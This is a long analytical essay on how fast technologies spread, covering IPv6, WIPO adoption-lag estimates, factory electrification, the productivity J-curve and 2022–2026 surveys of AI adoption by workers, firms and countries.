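Meanwhile, address sharing removed the urgency of moving to IPv6. It lets many devices use one IPv4 address, and a provider can introduce it without waiting for anyone else. By 2024, some 20 billion devices were sharing about 3 billion addresses. The central pool of unused addresses had run out in 2011, yet in 2024 an address cost only $30 to $40 on the open market.

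IPv6 use grew where companies had their own reason to adopt it. New mobile networks, such as Reliance Jio in India, had no old equipment to support and could save money by building on IPv6 from the start. Since 2024, Amazon has charged its cloud customers $0.005 an hour for each IPv4 address, or about $44 a year, so they now save money by moving to IPv6.

A few large companies can also adopt a technology on behalf of all their customers. More than half of the website hosts covered in CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* now offer IPv6, mostly because their hosting companies turned it on. In Brazil, where training and coordinated investment have gone on for two decades, 60% of users had IPv6 by 28 October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*. Most of those users probably didn't notice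 the change, just as most phone buyers didn't notice that their phones ran Linux.

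## Estimates across many technologies and countries

Showing whether technologies in general now spread faster than before requires the same measurement for many technologies over a long period, not just single histories such as those of IPv6 or ray tracing. Economists' closest measure is the adoption lag, the time from a technology's invention to its first use in a country. Their estimates suggest that this lag is less than half as long for technologies invented a century later. The most dramatic recent figures are less reliable, mainly because they start counting well after invention.

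### Estimating arrival dates from later use

Few countries recorded when someone there first used a telegraph or a tractor, so *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates first-use dates from how much of each technology a country used in later years. It covers 15 technologies in 166 countries.

The method relies on a regularity in the data. When researchers plot the use of a technology over time, the curves for different countries have much the same shape, but some sit further to the right and some sit lower. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, treat the sideways shift as the adoption lag and the vertical shift as the intensity of use. In simplified form, the curve is

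log use(t) = a + b × t + c × ln(t - invention year - lag)

Here, a sets the height of a country's curve, b is a steady long-run growth rate, and c sets how strongly the curve bends. The expression inside the last logarithm is the number of years since the technology arrived. If c is 1, the last term adds about 20 percentage points to annual growth five years after arrival, but 5 points after 20 years. We can therefore tell how long a country has had the technology from how quickly its growth slows, even if its records begin years later. A country that uses half as much of the technology every year as another has a lower a, but its curve bends in the same way.

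Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (2006) that a technology's spread no longer follows a logistic S-curve once researchers count how much adopters use it.

In 2026 Carsten Fink, María de las Mercedes Menéndez and Julio Raffo extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries for WIPO. They discarded any estimate that was too imprecise or that dated a technology's arrival in a country to more than ten years before its invention. They kept only 57% of the 2,233 combinations of country and technology, and only 49 of 139 for the telephone.

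Some of the usable estimates also look doubtful. The logarithm works only for positive numbers, so the estimated arrival must come before a country's first year of data. About half of the 86 usable estimates for tractors are 69 years, which puts the tractor's arrival in 1961, when many United Nations farm statistics begin. The average arrival date for electric cars is 2010, also the year their data start. These figures are probably the longest lags the data allow, and the true lags are shorter.

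### An average lag of 41 years

The average lag in the WIPO estimates is 41 years, and the median is 36. Comin and Hobijn found an average of 45 years, down from 47 in their 2008 draft of the same paper. The close agreement is weak confirmation, because the studies share a method and much of their data.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag in years | Countries with usable estimates |
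|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 38 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 | 29 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 49 |
| Car | 1885 | 39 | 60 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 35 |
| Kidney transplant | 1954 | 14 | 24 |
| Mobile phone | 1973 | 14 | 71 |
| Electric car | 1973 | 37 | 21 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 | 32 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 43 |
| 3G mobile network | 2001 | 7 | 43 |
| 4G mobile network | 2009 | 2 | 32 |

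WIPO's published report gives slightly different figures for some of these technologies: almost 50 years for the telegraph, about 36 for the car and under 20 for the mobile phone.

Lags vary more by technology than by country. Taken separately, differences between technologies account for about 58% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for about 28%.

### Whether the acceleration is real

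Newer technologies have much shorter lags. The average lag is 55 years for technologies invented before 1950 and 17 years for those invented since, weighting each technology by its number of usable estimates. WIPO estimates that a technology invented a century after another took about half as long to reach advanced economies and about 30% as long to reach developing economies.

Part of this could be bias from unfinished cases. The 4G data end in 2023, so they cannot include a wait of more than 14 years, while some countries waited more than a century for the telegraph.

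A fairer test compares technologies over the same number of years after invention. About a tenth of the 60 countries in the car sample had cars within 12 years of their invention, while nearly all of the 43 countries in the internet sample had the internet within 10. Late adopters are unlikely to change the 4G figure much, since 4G coverage has largely levelled off around the world, but they could change the figure for electric cars, because those data cover only 26 countries.

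The mix of technologies is a bigger problem. Six of the 13 technologies invented since 1950 are digital: the mobile phone, the personal computer, the internet and three generations of mobile network. Their average lag is 10 years. Without them, the average for the period rises from 17 years to 27, which is still half the average for earlier inventions.

Of the other seven, oxygen steelmaking, heart surgery, and kidney and liver transplants took 15 years on average, although most of the estimates for the three medical procedures probably come from rich countries. Solar power, wind power and electric cars took 39 years, as long as the petrol car. Even allowing for the doubtful electric-car figure, energy and transport show little sign of the acceleration.

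WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* gives genetically modified crops as another example of a recent technology that moved slowly. They take an average of 16.5 years to go from discovery to regulatory approval, partly because developers have to adapt them to local soils, climates and pests. Once approved, they can spread quickly. Genetically modified cotton covered 80% of cotton land in the United States in about 10 years, and the same share in South Africa in five.

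The third weakness is the choice of starting dates. WIPO dates solar power from the first silicon cell in 1954 and electric cars from a General Motors prototype in 1973. It dates mobile networks from their commercial launch, such as 4G's in Norway in 2009, which leaves out the years of development. The estimated lags for 4G range from about four years before launch to four years after, so the error is as large as the average lag of two years.

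These late starts undermine WIPO's most striking result, that the lag for technologies invented since 1990 shrinks by 5.7% with each later year of invention, about six times as fast as before. The only technologies in that group are 2G, 3G and 4G, and each could use towers and customers that earlier mobile networks had built up. Technologies invented before 1990 give a more reliable estimate of 0.92% a year, which compounds to a lag about 60% shorter for a technology invented a century later.

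Chatbots are the newest technology in these comparisons. WIPO contrasts the four decades that the telegraph and the car took to reach countries around the world with the days that ChatGPT took. *Does technology spread faster than ever before?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) compares 4G's two-year lag with ChatGPT's 500 million users within months. These two figures do not form a trend, because the first is based on an average date of first use and the second is a count of users.

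The "days" are also counted from the release of ChatGPT, a finished product. Counting from OpenAI's first GPT language model, published in 2018, gives a lag of between four and five years, close to the internet's six. Counting from the neural networks of 1960 gives more than 60 years, though that is more like dating the car from the first steam engine.

Even on the four-year count, chatbots spread between countries far faster than the car or the telegraph. Early use was concentrated in the United States, which produced more than 70% of the traffic to generative AI services at launch, about 25% a month later and around 20% after that.

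### How much countries use a technology

A technology can reach a country early without being used heavily there. WIPO reports that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones, after allowing for differences in income. The true figure may be lower, because the 53% averages all 1,275 usable estimates, including 347 for advanced economies, which raise it. A regression in the same paper that separates the two groups gives 44%.

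The gap varies widely between technologies. On the first measure, intensity is 24% for cars, 28% for telephones and 44% for the internet, but 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. For most of the past two centuries, newer inventions had wider gaps than older ones. WIPO concludes that recent digital technologies have begun to reverse this trend.

The evidence for that reversal is weak because the data on 2G, 3G and 4G measure how many people live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Coverage cannot exceed 100% of the population, so the gap is bound to close as poorer countries finish building their networks.

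Even coverage starts out unequal with each new generation. In 2023, 74% of Europeans had access to 5G, compared with 12% of Africans.

### Household products in one country

Comparisons between countries provide little evidence of how fast a technology spreads after it arrives. Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, studied the spread of 31 electrical products in American homes between 1923 and 1996. He thought there was little evidence for the common belief that new products were spreading faster, and that earlier studies had used weak methods.

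The study measured speed by the growth rate r of the logistic curve, and found that products had begun to spread substantially faster. In the mid-20th century, a product that had just begun to spread could take more than a decade to approach saturation, and by the 1980s that time had roughly halved, according to WIPO's summary. Microwave ovens and personal computers took about half as long as refrigerators and washing machines had.

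Much of the change occurred because households had become richer, low unemployment made them more willing to spend, and some products could use existing infrastructure, as televisions used broadcast networks. A product launched in a poorer country or during a recession might not spread as fast.

The study measures only how technologies spread once they are on sale, and leaves out the years between invention and the first sales. For the technologies in Gross and colleagues' list, that earlier stage took a median of 18 years, about half of the total. Doubling the speed at which a product spreads once on sale would therefore cut the total time from invention to widespread use by only about a quarter.

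### Patent citations

Knowledge about a technology can spread before anyone uses it. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report* (2026) measures this spread by how long it takes inventors in another country to cite a patent in one of their own. The average time to the first such citation fell by roughly 30%, from about 2.8 years in the early 1970s to just under 2 in 2020, although WIPO describes the fall as a halving.

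In 1988 a first citation from abroad took 12% longer than one from the same country, but by 2020 the difference had almost disappeared. WIPO attributes the faster flow of knowledge largely to online patent databases, automatic translation and cheaper communication.

Biopharmaceutical patents followed an unusual path. Their wait was 5% shorter than the average for all fields in 1970 and 10% shorter by the early 2000s. The trend reversed in the early 2010s, and at its worst the wait was 25% longer than average. The average is around two years, so this added only about six months to the decades that a drug takes. The wait for information technology patents went from 5% shorter than average in 1970 to 15% shorter in 2020.

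These figures cannot show slow diffusion. WIPO counts only citations within five years of filing and leaves out patents that nobody cites in that time, so an invention that nobody cited for 20 years has no effect on the average. Patent examiners also add many of the citations, sometimes to documents the inventor never read.

Scientific papers take much longer to receive their first citation in a patent, about 10 years on average, excluding papers that no patent has cited. The contrast suggests that better databases help inventors find each other's work but do much less to help them turn a scientific finding into something worth patenting.

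### The wait before invention

All these lags start once there is something to use, buy or cite. There is also an earlier lag, between when an invention becomes technically possible and when someone makes it. In 2026 Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology and industry, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to estimate this earlier lag for 166 inventions.

Most of the inventions in the study could not have appeared much earlier than they did, according to *Ideas Behind Their Time*, an account of the study on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Powered flight, for example, needed an engine that was light for its power. Such engines appeared around 1880, which made an aeroplane feasible by the late 1880s, about 15 years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The gap was far longer for the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete.

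An invention that appears soon after it becomes possible does not necessarily spread quickly. The aeroplane was one such invention, but in the WIPO estimates air travel took another 28 years to reach the average country.

The dates depend on Claude's judgement about what each invention needed, and they could be too early or too late. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, warns that anyone who says an invention could have come earlier has to check every part, material and manufacturing process, because one minor detail can hold up the whole invention. If Claude missed such a detail, its date for when the invention became feasible is too early, and its estimate of the wait is too long.

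The opposite error may be more common. Histories of technology usually explain an invention by describing the advances just before it, so a model trained on them could treat those advances as essential even where an inventor could have managed without them. Most inventions would then appear to arrive soon after they became possible, which is the pattern Potter found.

The long waits are easier to believe for simple inventions. The first stethoscope was a paper tube, so there were few parts to check. Chemists had known how to make ether since the 16th century, but surgeons only began using it as an anaesthetic in the 1840s. Potter published his full prompt and Claude's answers, so historians can check the harder cases.

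The list contains only things that somebody eventually invented, so checking those answers cannot remove the survivorship bias. If a useful device has been possible for 50 years and nobody has thought of it, the study cannot include that wait.

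## The delay between adoption and productivity

A technology can be in wide use for years before it makes an economy noticeably more productive. Electric motors supplied a quarter of the power in American factories by 1909, but factory productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared that delay with the slow productivity growth of his own time, when computers were spreading through offices. Economists now make the same comparison to explain why AI has had so little measurable effect.

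### Forty years of factory electrification

In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually drove all the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes metal shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected them to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

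Thomas Edison began selling electricity from central power stations in 1882, and electricity probably first drove factory machinery a year later. Early buyers replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. According to David, motors still supplied less than 5% of factory power and 3% of homes had electric light by 1899, and both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

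In the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each driven by its own motor through a short shaft, so they could switch off groups they weren't using. This "group drive" typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the saving came to less than 1% of the total.

The larger gain came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and run overhead cranes where the shafts had been. Owners reported output gains of 20% to 30% or more from the same floor space, machinery and workers. An engineering professor collected these reports in 1901 from meetings that also attracted people who sold electrical equipment, so the reports may overstate the gains. Still, some manufacturers evidently knew that unit drive could raise output almost two decades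 before the productivity surge.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

The motors' share rose by 25 to 30 percentage points in each of the last two decades in the table, but output per hour grew by 12% in the first and 72% in the second. Installing more motors therefore probably doesn't explain the faster growth in the second decade by itself. Either factories had begun to use their motors differently, or something else had changed after the First World War.

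In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), David and Wright argue that electrification sharply raised productivity in American manufacturing, but only after a long delay. Total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital combined, grew by 0.2% a year in the sector from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3% a year over the next decade. They attribute the delay mostly to old buildings, since a firm whose steam-age factory still worked had little to gain by replacing it. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms could build new factories around unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor.

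Labour had also become expensive. The war and then new laws cut off mass immigration from Europe, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. That gave employers another reason to reorganise, so electricity was not the only cause of the surge. But if firms had only been replacing costly workers with machines, output per unit of capital would probably have kept falling, as it had for forty years. Instead it rose by half, and it tended to rise more in industries that had electrified more.

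*Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years* (Field, 2006) attributes 83% of productivity growth in the US private economy outside farming between 1919 and 1929 to manufacturing. Other countries had similar but milder surges. David and Wright report that productivity growth in Japanese manufacturing roughly doubled in the 1920s, to 4.3% a year, and that in Britain it rose from 0.6% before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937.

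The length of the American delay depends on the threshold for widespread use. Motors passed 20% of factory power before 1909, at least ten years before the surge, but they passed 50% almost exactly when it began.

Evidence from individual factories also complicates David's account. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) found that North Carolina manufacturers who electrified between 1905 and 1926 raised their productivity relative to those who did not, and it links delays in adoption to power transmission and finance. Some of the national delay therefore came from factories that had not yet electrified, rather than from a lag between electrification and its benefits. A forecaster who adds a full productivity delay to a full adoption delay may count some years twice.

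### The productivity J-curve

Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning that most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving and it prompts further inventions. Such technologies usually need complementary investment, which is spending on skills, equipment and reorganisation, before they pay off. Computers also needed this investment, and the full return could take years to arrive. The Economics Observatory, a British website on economic research, notes that firms that used computers heavily in the 1990s also tended to rely more on teams, spread decisions more widely and train staff more.

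National statistics count a new computer as investment, but mostly not the weeks that staff spend learning to use it and managers spend redesigning jobs. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how this distorts measured productivity. While firms are training and reorganising, the statistics include the labour but not the useful assets it creates, so they understate productivity. Later, those assets raise output but aren't counted as an input, so the statistics overstate productivity. A graph of the error over time dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J.

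Suppose a firm produces 100 units a year, and a new technology immediately makes it 5% more productive. For two years, the firm diverts 10 units' worth of staff time a year to training and reorganisation. Every 10 units diverted this way adds 3 units to output in each later year. The firm's workforce and recorded equipment stay the same.

| Year | Total produced | Training and reorganisation (unrecorded) | Measured output | True productivity |
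|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 10 | 95 | 105 |
| 2 | 108 | 10 | 98 | 105 |
| 3 | 111 | 0 | 111 | 105 |

True productivity here is total production minus the 3 or 6 units that come from the earlier investment. It rises by 5% in year 1, while measured productivity falls by 5%. In year 3, measured productivity rises by 13%, although true productivity has not changed since year 1.

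For a whole economy, the size of the error in a given year is

true growth - measured growth = h × s × (growth of investment - growth of capital)

Here h is the hidden investment that goes with each dollar of recorded investment in the technology, and s is that recorded investment as a share of output. If h is 9, s is 1%, and investment grows by 20% a year while the capital stock grows by 5%, official figures understate productivity growth by 1.35 percentage points. The error disappears once investment and capital grow at the same rate, even if hidden investment is still large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found roughly this for research and development, on which companies have spent steadily for decades.

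Hidden assets are hard to measure, so the economists inferred them from share prices. An earlier study had found that each dollar of computer equipment was associated with about $12 of a company's market value. Investors might have been valuing the training and reorganisation that accompanied the computers, but they might also have been valuing market power or been too optimistic. The economists also lacked data on individual firms' software, so they assumed a similar ratio for it.

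On these assumptions, American productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017. The correction to the level is large, but the gap widened by only about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. Official productivity growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017, so hidden investment explains little of the slowdown. The computer boom that David's comparison had seemed to imply did arrive and lasted about a decade. For AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the distortion was still small but growing.

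### What firms and workers have gained from AI

The most direct evidence of a J-curve for AI comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses data for 2017 and 2021 collected with the US Census Bureau. Factories that used AI lost productivity at first and gained in the medium term. Much of the early loss was real and not a statistical error, since unfinished goods piled up while firms bought robots and cut staff. McElheran told the MIT Sloan business school that AI requires "systemic change", which established firms find especially difficult.

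Early adopters that survived the initial losses later gained on average, so survivorship bias makes adopting AI look less risky than it was. The data also predate ChatGPT and cover AI in industrial production, which is probably harder to introduce than a chatbot.

Generative AI has produced large gains on individual tasks. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, reports productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. Gains were generally smaller in natural experiments, where researchers study a change they did not arrange. In Denmark, the economic effects were below 1%.

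These results can all be right. If AI cuts the time for certain tasks by 25%, and those tasks fill 4% of the working week, it saves 1% of working hours. More than 70% of the experiments tested simple, well-defined tasks, which are only part of most jobs.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites a McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI reported no tangible effect on their overall earnings. Many of the same firms did report lower costs in particular departments, but these savings may not show up in earnings because competition can force firms to pass them on to customers. In September 2025, Baily and colleagues thought it was too early to say whether generative AI would raise productivity growth across the economy. They list trials in which call-centre staff became 14% more productive and programmers finished a task about 56%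 faster, but those trials tested tools from 2024 or earlier, which could do much less than current ones.

### Telling a delayed effect from a small one

One would expect a weak result if AI will eventually have a large effect but firms are still reorganising, and equally if AI only ever saves a little time on a limited set of tasks.

Baily and colleagues compare generative AI with the light bulb and the dynamo. The light bulb added to productivity growth only while it was spreading. The dynamo, which generates electricity, affected growth for longer because it led to further inventions and new ways of organising work. They find substantial evidence that generative AI is more like the dynamo, and that it also makes research more efficient. This is a reason to expect a larger effect on productivity, but it doesn't establish how large the effect will be or when it will come.

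The J-curve explains today's weak productivity figures only if firms are making the hidden investments, and many don't seem to be. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that traditional companies often changed their organisation very little, even when individual workers became more productive. Those companies resemble the mills that attached a motor to their old shafts. They get a small gain now, but they haven't begun the costly years of reorganisation and may never do so.

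The J-curve can be used to excuse any disappointing figure, since a bad year can always be described as a year of investment. Researchers could help test it by comparing firms that reorganised around AI with similar firms that did not, over a long enough period and with those that failed or gave up kept in the sample. If the effect is large but delayed, the reorganised firms should pull further ahead after their spending on training and redesign levels off. If the gap is still only a few per cent after ten years, a small effect would be the better explanation. Ten years is roughly the time between American factories getting a fifth of their power from electricity and the surge in their productivity.

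National figures could also help show whether AI is raising productivity. In the 1920s, productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, and a large effect from AI should also reach well beyond the companies that make chips and software. Rapid growth would have to last more than a year to be good evidence, because the firm in the example recorded its 13% jump in a year when its true productivity did not rise.

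## Surveys and usage records of AI since 2022

The US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI, so economists know far more about AI's early spread than about that of the car or the electric motor. Recent American figures still range from 5%, the share of working hours that people spend using generative AI, to 86%, the share of firms using AI in one survey of small businesses.

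### Where the AI clock starts

AI has several plausible dates of invention. One is 1960, which Brooks gives for the modern neural network. Another is late 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet beat other methods at labelling images. In June 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write a few coherent paragraphs, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT.

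Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, put AI on the same clock as three earlier technologies:

| Technology | Breakthrough | First usable product | Mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison's lamp and first New York power station, 1879–82 | Niagara transmission line, 1896 | none given |
| Computer | microprocessor, 1971 | first mass-market personal computers, 1977 | IBM PC, 1981 |
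| Internet | none given | commercial opening, 1995 | none given |
| AI | AlexNet, 2012 | GPT-2, 2019 | ChatGPT, 2022 |

On these dates, the wait from breakthrough to product shrank from 14 years for electricity to six for computers and AI.

That conclusion depends on counting Edison's power station as part of the breakthrough, although it had paying customers within months. If the station was the first product, electricity took at most three years to get from breakthrough to product, and the wait has since grown. Niagara is a defensible choice of first product for factories, which needed cheap power in bulk. But GPT-2 would not meet such a strict standard, because hardly any business could have relied on it. OpenAI released GPT-2 for free in stages and first sold access to a language model, GPT-3, in June 2020, seven and a half years after AlexNet.

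AlexNet is also an odd breakthrough to choose as the starting point for a chatbot, since it labelled pictures. The transformer is a much closer precursor, but Esposito and Zhang leave it out. A product followed the transformer after three years.

When AI came into widespread use depends on whether one counts workers or firms. Gallup found that 21% of American employees used AI at work in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). In May 2026, the Census Bureau's survey showed for the first time that more than a fifth of firms used AI, according to figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

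| Clock starts at | Years to a fifth of US employees (mid-2023) | Years to a fifth of US firms (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Modern neural network, 1960 | 63 | 66 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 4 | 7 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | about 0.5 | 3.5 |

AI reached a fifth of employees in less than a third of the time that the fastest technology on Gross and colleagues' list took to reach a fifth of its peak use, if the count starts with the transformer. But AI was slower than everything on that list except the car if the count starts in 1960. The comparison is loose because nobody knows yet where AI use will peak.

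### The comparison with the internet

Esposito and Zhang also compare how many people used each technology at work. The share of employed Americans using the internet there rose from 16% in 1997 to 26% in 2000 and 42% in 2001, six years after the internet opened to commercial use. The share using generative AI rose from 33% in mid-2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026, seven years after GPT-2's release. They conclude that AI is spreading at work about as fast as the internet did, and much faster than the personal computer, which took 16 years to reach a similar level.

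Appel, McCrory and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe faster adoption of AI, writing in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that AI took two years to reach adoption rates that the internet took around five years to reach. The two accounts differ mainly because the two years are counted from about the release of ChatGPT and the seven years from GPT-2.

ChatGPT's release in 2022 is a fairer starting point than GPT-2's in 2019 for comparing AI with the internet of 1995. By 1995 an office worker could buy an internet connection and a browser, whereas using GPT-2 took some programming. The internet had also been running since 1983, so both the 1995 and 2022 starting dates leave out the technology's formative phase. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Between 16% and 26% used the internet at the same point after 1995, so AI has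 spread roughly twice as fast.

The 45% figure, from May 2026, may be a little high. The same survey's August figure was 40.5%, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The survey covered nearly 14,000 workers over the four waves up to May, or about 3,500 a wave, according to Exame's *Pesquisa do Fed mostra que uso de IA generativa no trabalho subiu* (2026). Chance alone would rarely produce a 4.5-point fall in samples of that size, so summer holidays or a change in who answered may have contributed, but one low wave is weak evidence that workers are giving up AI.

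Esposito and Zhang's figures for use at home are harder to interpret. They compare the share of adults who use generative AI with the share of households that had internet access, and a household has access even if only one member goes online.

### The latest American figures

The Harvard tracker draws on an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. Its question for workers is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a page in FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares that survey with the Census Bureau's and with an Atlanta Federal Reserve survey of business executives. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 people who had taken its course for small-business owners, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

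| Group | Survey | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI for any purpose | Harvard tracker | August 2026 | 60.8% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Harvard tracker | August 2026 | 40.5% |
| Employees who use AI at work | Gallup | February 2026 | 50% |
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | Census Bureau | 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |
| Workers whose employer uses AI | Atlanta Federal Reserve | November 2025 | 78% |
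| Small businesses on the Goldman Sachs course that use AI | Goldman Sachs | August 2026 | 86% |

### Why the surveys disagree

Changing the wording of a survey question can change the measured rate of AI use as much as a year of growth does. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the share rose to 17%. Among manufacturers, the share rose by 159%, according to Allen, presumably because many factories use AI in the office but not on the production line.

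In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again, to ask firms whether they use "Super Intelligence", the name a presidential order had told government agencies to use for AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new name has made little difference so far. The share of firms reporting use was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

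Short-term changes can also mislead. Willison recalls a September 2025 chart, drawn by the investment firm Apollo from Census data, in which AI use among firms with at least 250 employees seemed to be falling, from about 14% to 12%. Under the broader wording, the share then rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

The best measure of growth comes from the ten and a half months between the two changes of wording, when the share of all firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. If every firm eventually uses AI, this implies a logistic growth rate of about 0.5 per year. At that rate, the share takes almost nine years to rise from 10% to 90%, which is a little slower than the spread of internet addresses and about half as fast as that of AI notices on Steam.

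Counting firms also gives a very different result from counting people. According to Allen, about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while those with 250 or more make up under 1% of firms but employ 56% of the workforce. Large firms use AI more, so counting every firm equally gives a lower adoption rate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyses the Census survey for late 2025, puts AI use at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

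Weighting by employees therefore explains only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census Bureau's 18% and the Atlanta survey's 78%. The economist John Haltiwanger, who advises the Census Bureau, explained much of the rest in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). He got figures of 50% to 70% from the Census data for larger firms in industries that use AI heavily, such as finance and information. The Atlanta survey reached only about 1,000 firms, and its sample probably leans towards firms like these. Allen treats the survey's result as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI through their employer.

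The Census figure misses some use of AI. In late 2025 about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, but firms that reported using AI employed only 32% of workers. Even if everyone at those firms used it, at least 9% of workers must have been using it elsewhere. Some were probably using it without their employer's knowledge. Others work for the government or for themselves, and the Census survey covers only businesses with employees. About a tenth of the people who answer the survey for their firm also say they don't know whether the firm uses AI.

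The Goldman Sachs figure is the least representative, because owners who sign up for a business course and later answer a survey about it are likely to be keener than most to try new tools. In the Census data, only 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees use AI.

### Many users, few hours

Surveys count someone who asked a chatbot one question last month as a user. In Gallup's February poll, 50% of employees used AI at work, but only 28% used it at least a few times a week and 13% daily.

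According to the Harvard tracker, people spend 5.3% of all working hours using generative AI. If users work the same hours as everyone else, the average user spends about 13% of their working time using it, or five hours in a 40-hour week. Executives use it less. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI and that more than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

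Records of factory electrification measure how much power came from motors rather than how many factories had one, so hours of AI use are a better comparison than numbers of users. On that basis, AI in 2026 is about where electric motors were in 1899, when they supplied just under 5% of factory power. Motors reached that share 17 years after Edison's first power station, while AI has reached a similar level four years after ChatGPT's release.

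Use also varies between tasks. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed each worker the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which they did and which of those they used AI for. The St. Louis Fed's summary of the results, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), reports that at least a fifth of workers used AI in more than 80% of occupations. At least half used it in 40% of occupations, but less than 3% of tasks had that level of use. Bick and colleagues call this adoption "widespread but shallow". Firms show the same pattern. Of those that had adopted AI in late 2025, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions.

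Hours of use may become a worse measure as AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, take on more work. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) reported that someone writing a blog post with Claude in a chat typically went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth. A typical session that produced a blog post in Claude Code, the company's tool for agents, contained one human instruction. The Claude Code user spends less time with AI but hands over more of the work.

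In *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Rai uses figures from Anthropic's IPO filing. The value of the company's own use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, doubling about once a month. In April it exceeded the company's monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares, for the first time.

Few firms are like Anthropic, which uses Claude to build the next Claude and doesn't pay the list price, but its customers' spending has also grown quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, while the share of American workers using generative AI rose from 31% to between 40% and 45%. Greater use per customer explains only part of the revenue growth, because Anthropic also gained customers in other countries and probably won some from rivals.

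### Countries and industries

AI reached almost every country at once, but some use it far more than others. Anthropic measures this for Claude with an index:

index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of the working-age population

A score of 1 means that a country uses Claude as much as expected for its population. In the June 2026 edition, Australia leads with 6.40, followed by Singapore with 5.81 and Switzerland with 5.02, according to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*. Uruguay scores 1.89, Brazil 0.96, Mexico 0.63 and Haiti 0.14. Use per working-age person is therefore about 46 times as high in Australia as in Haiti.

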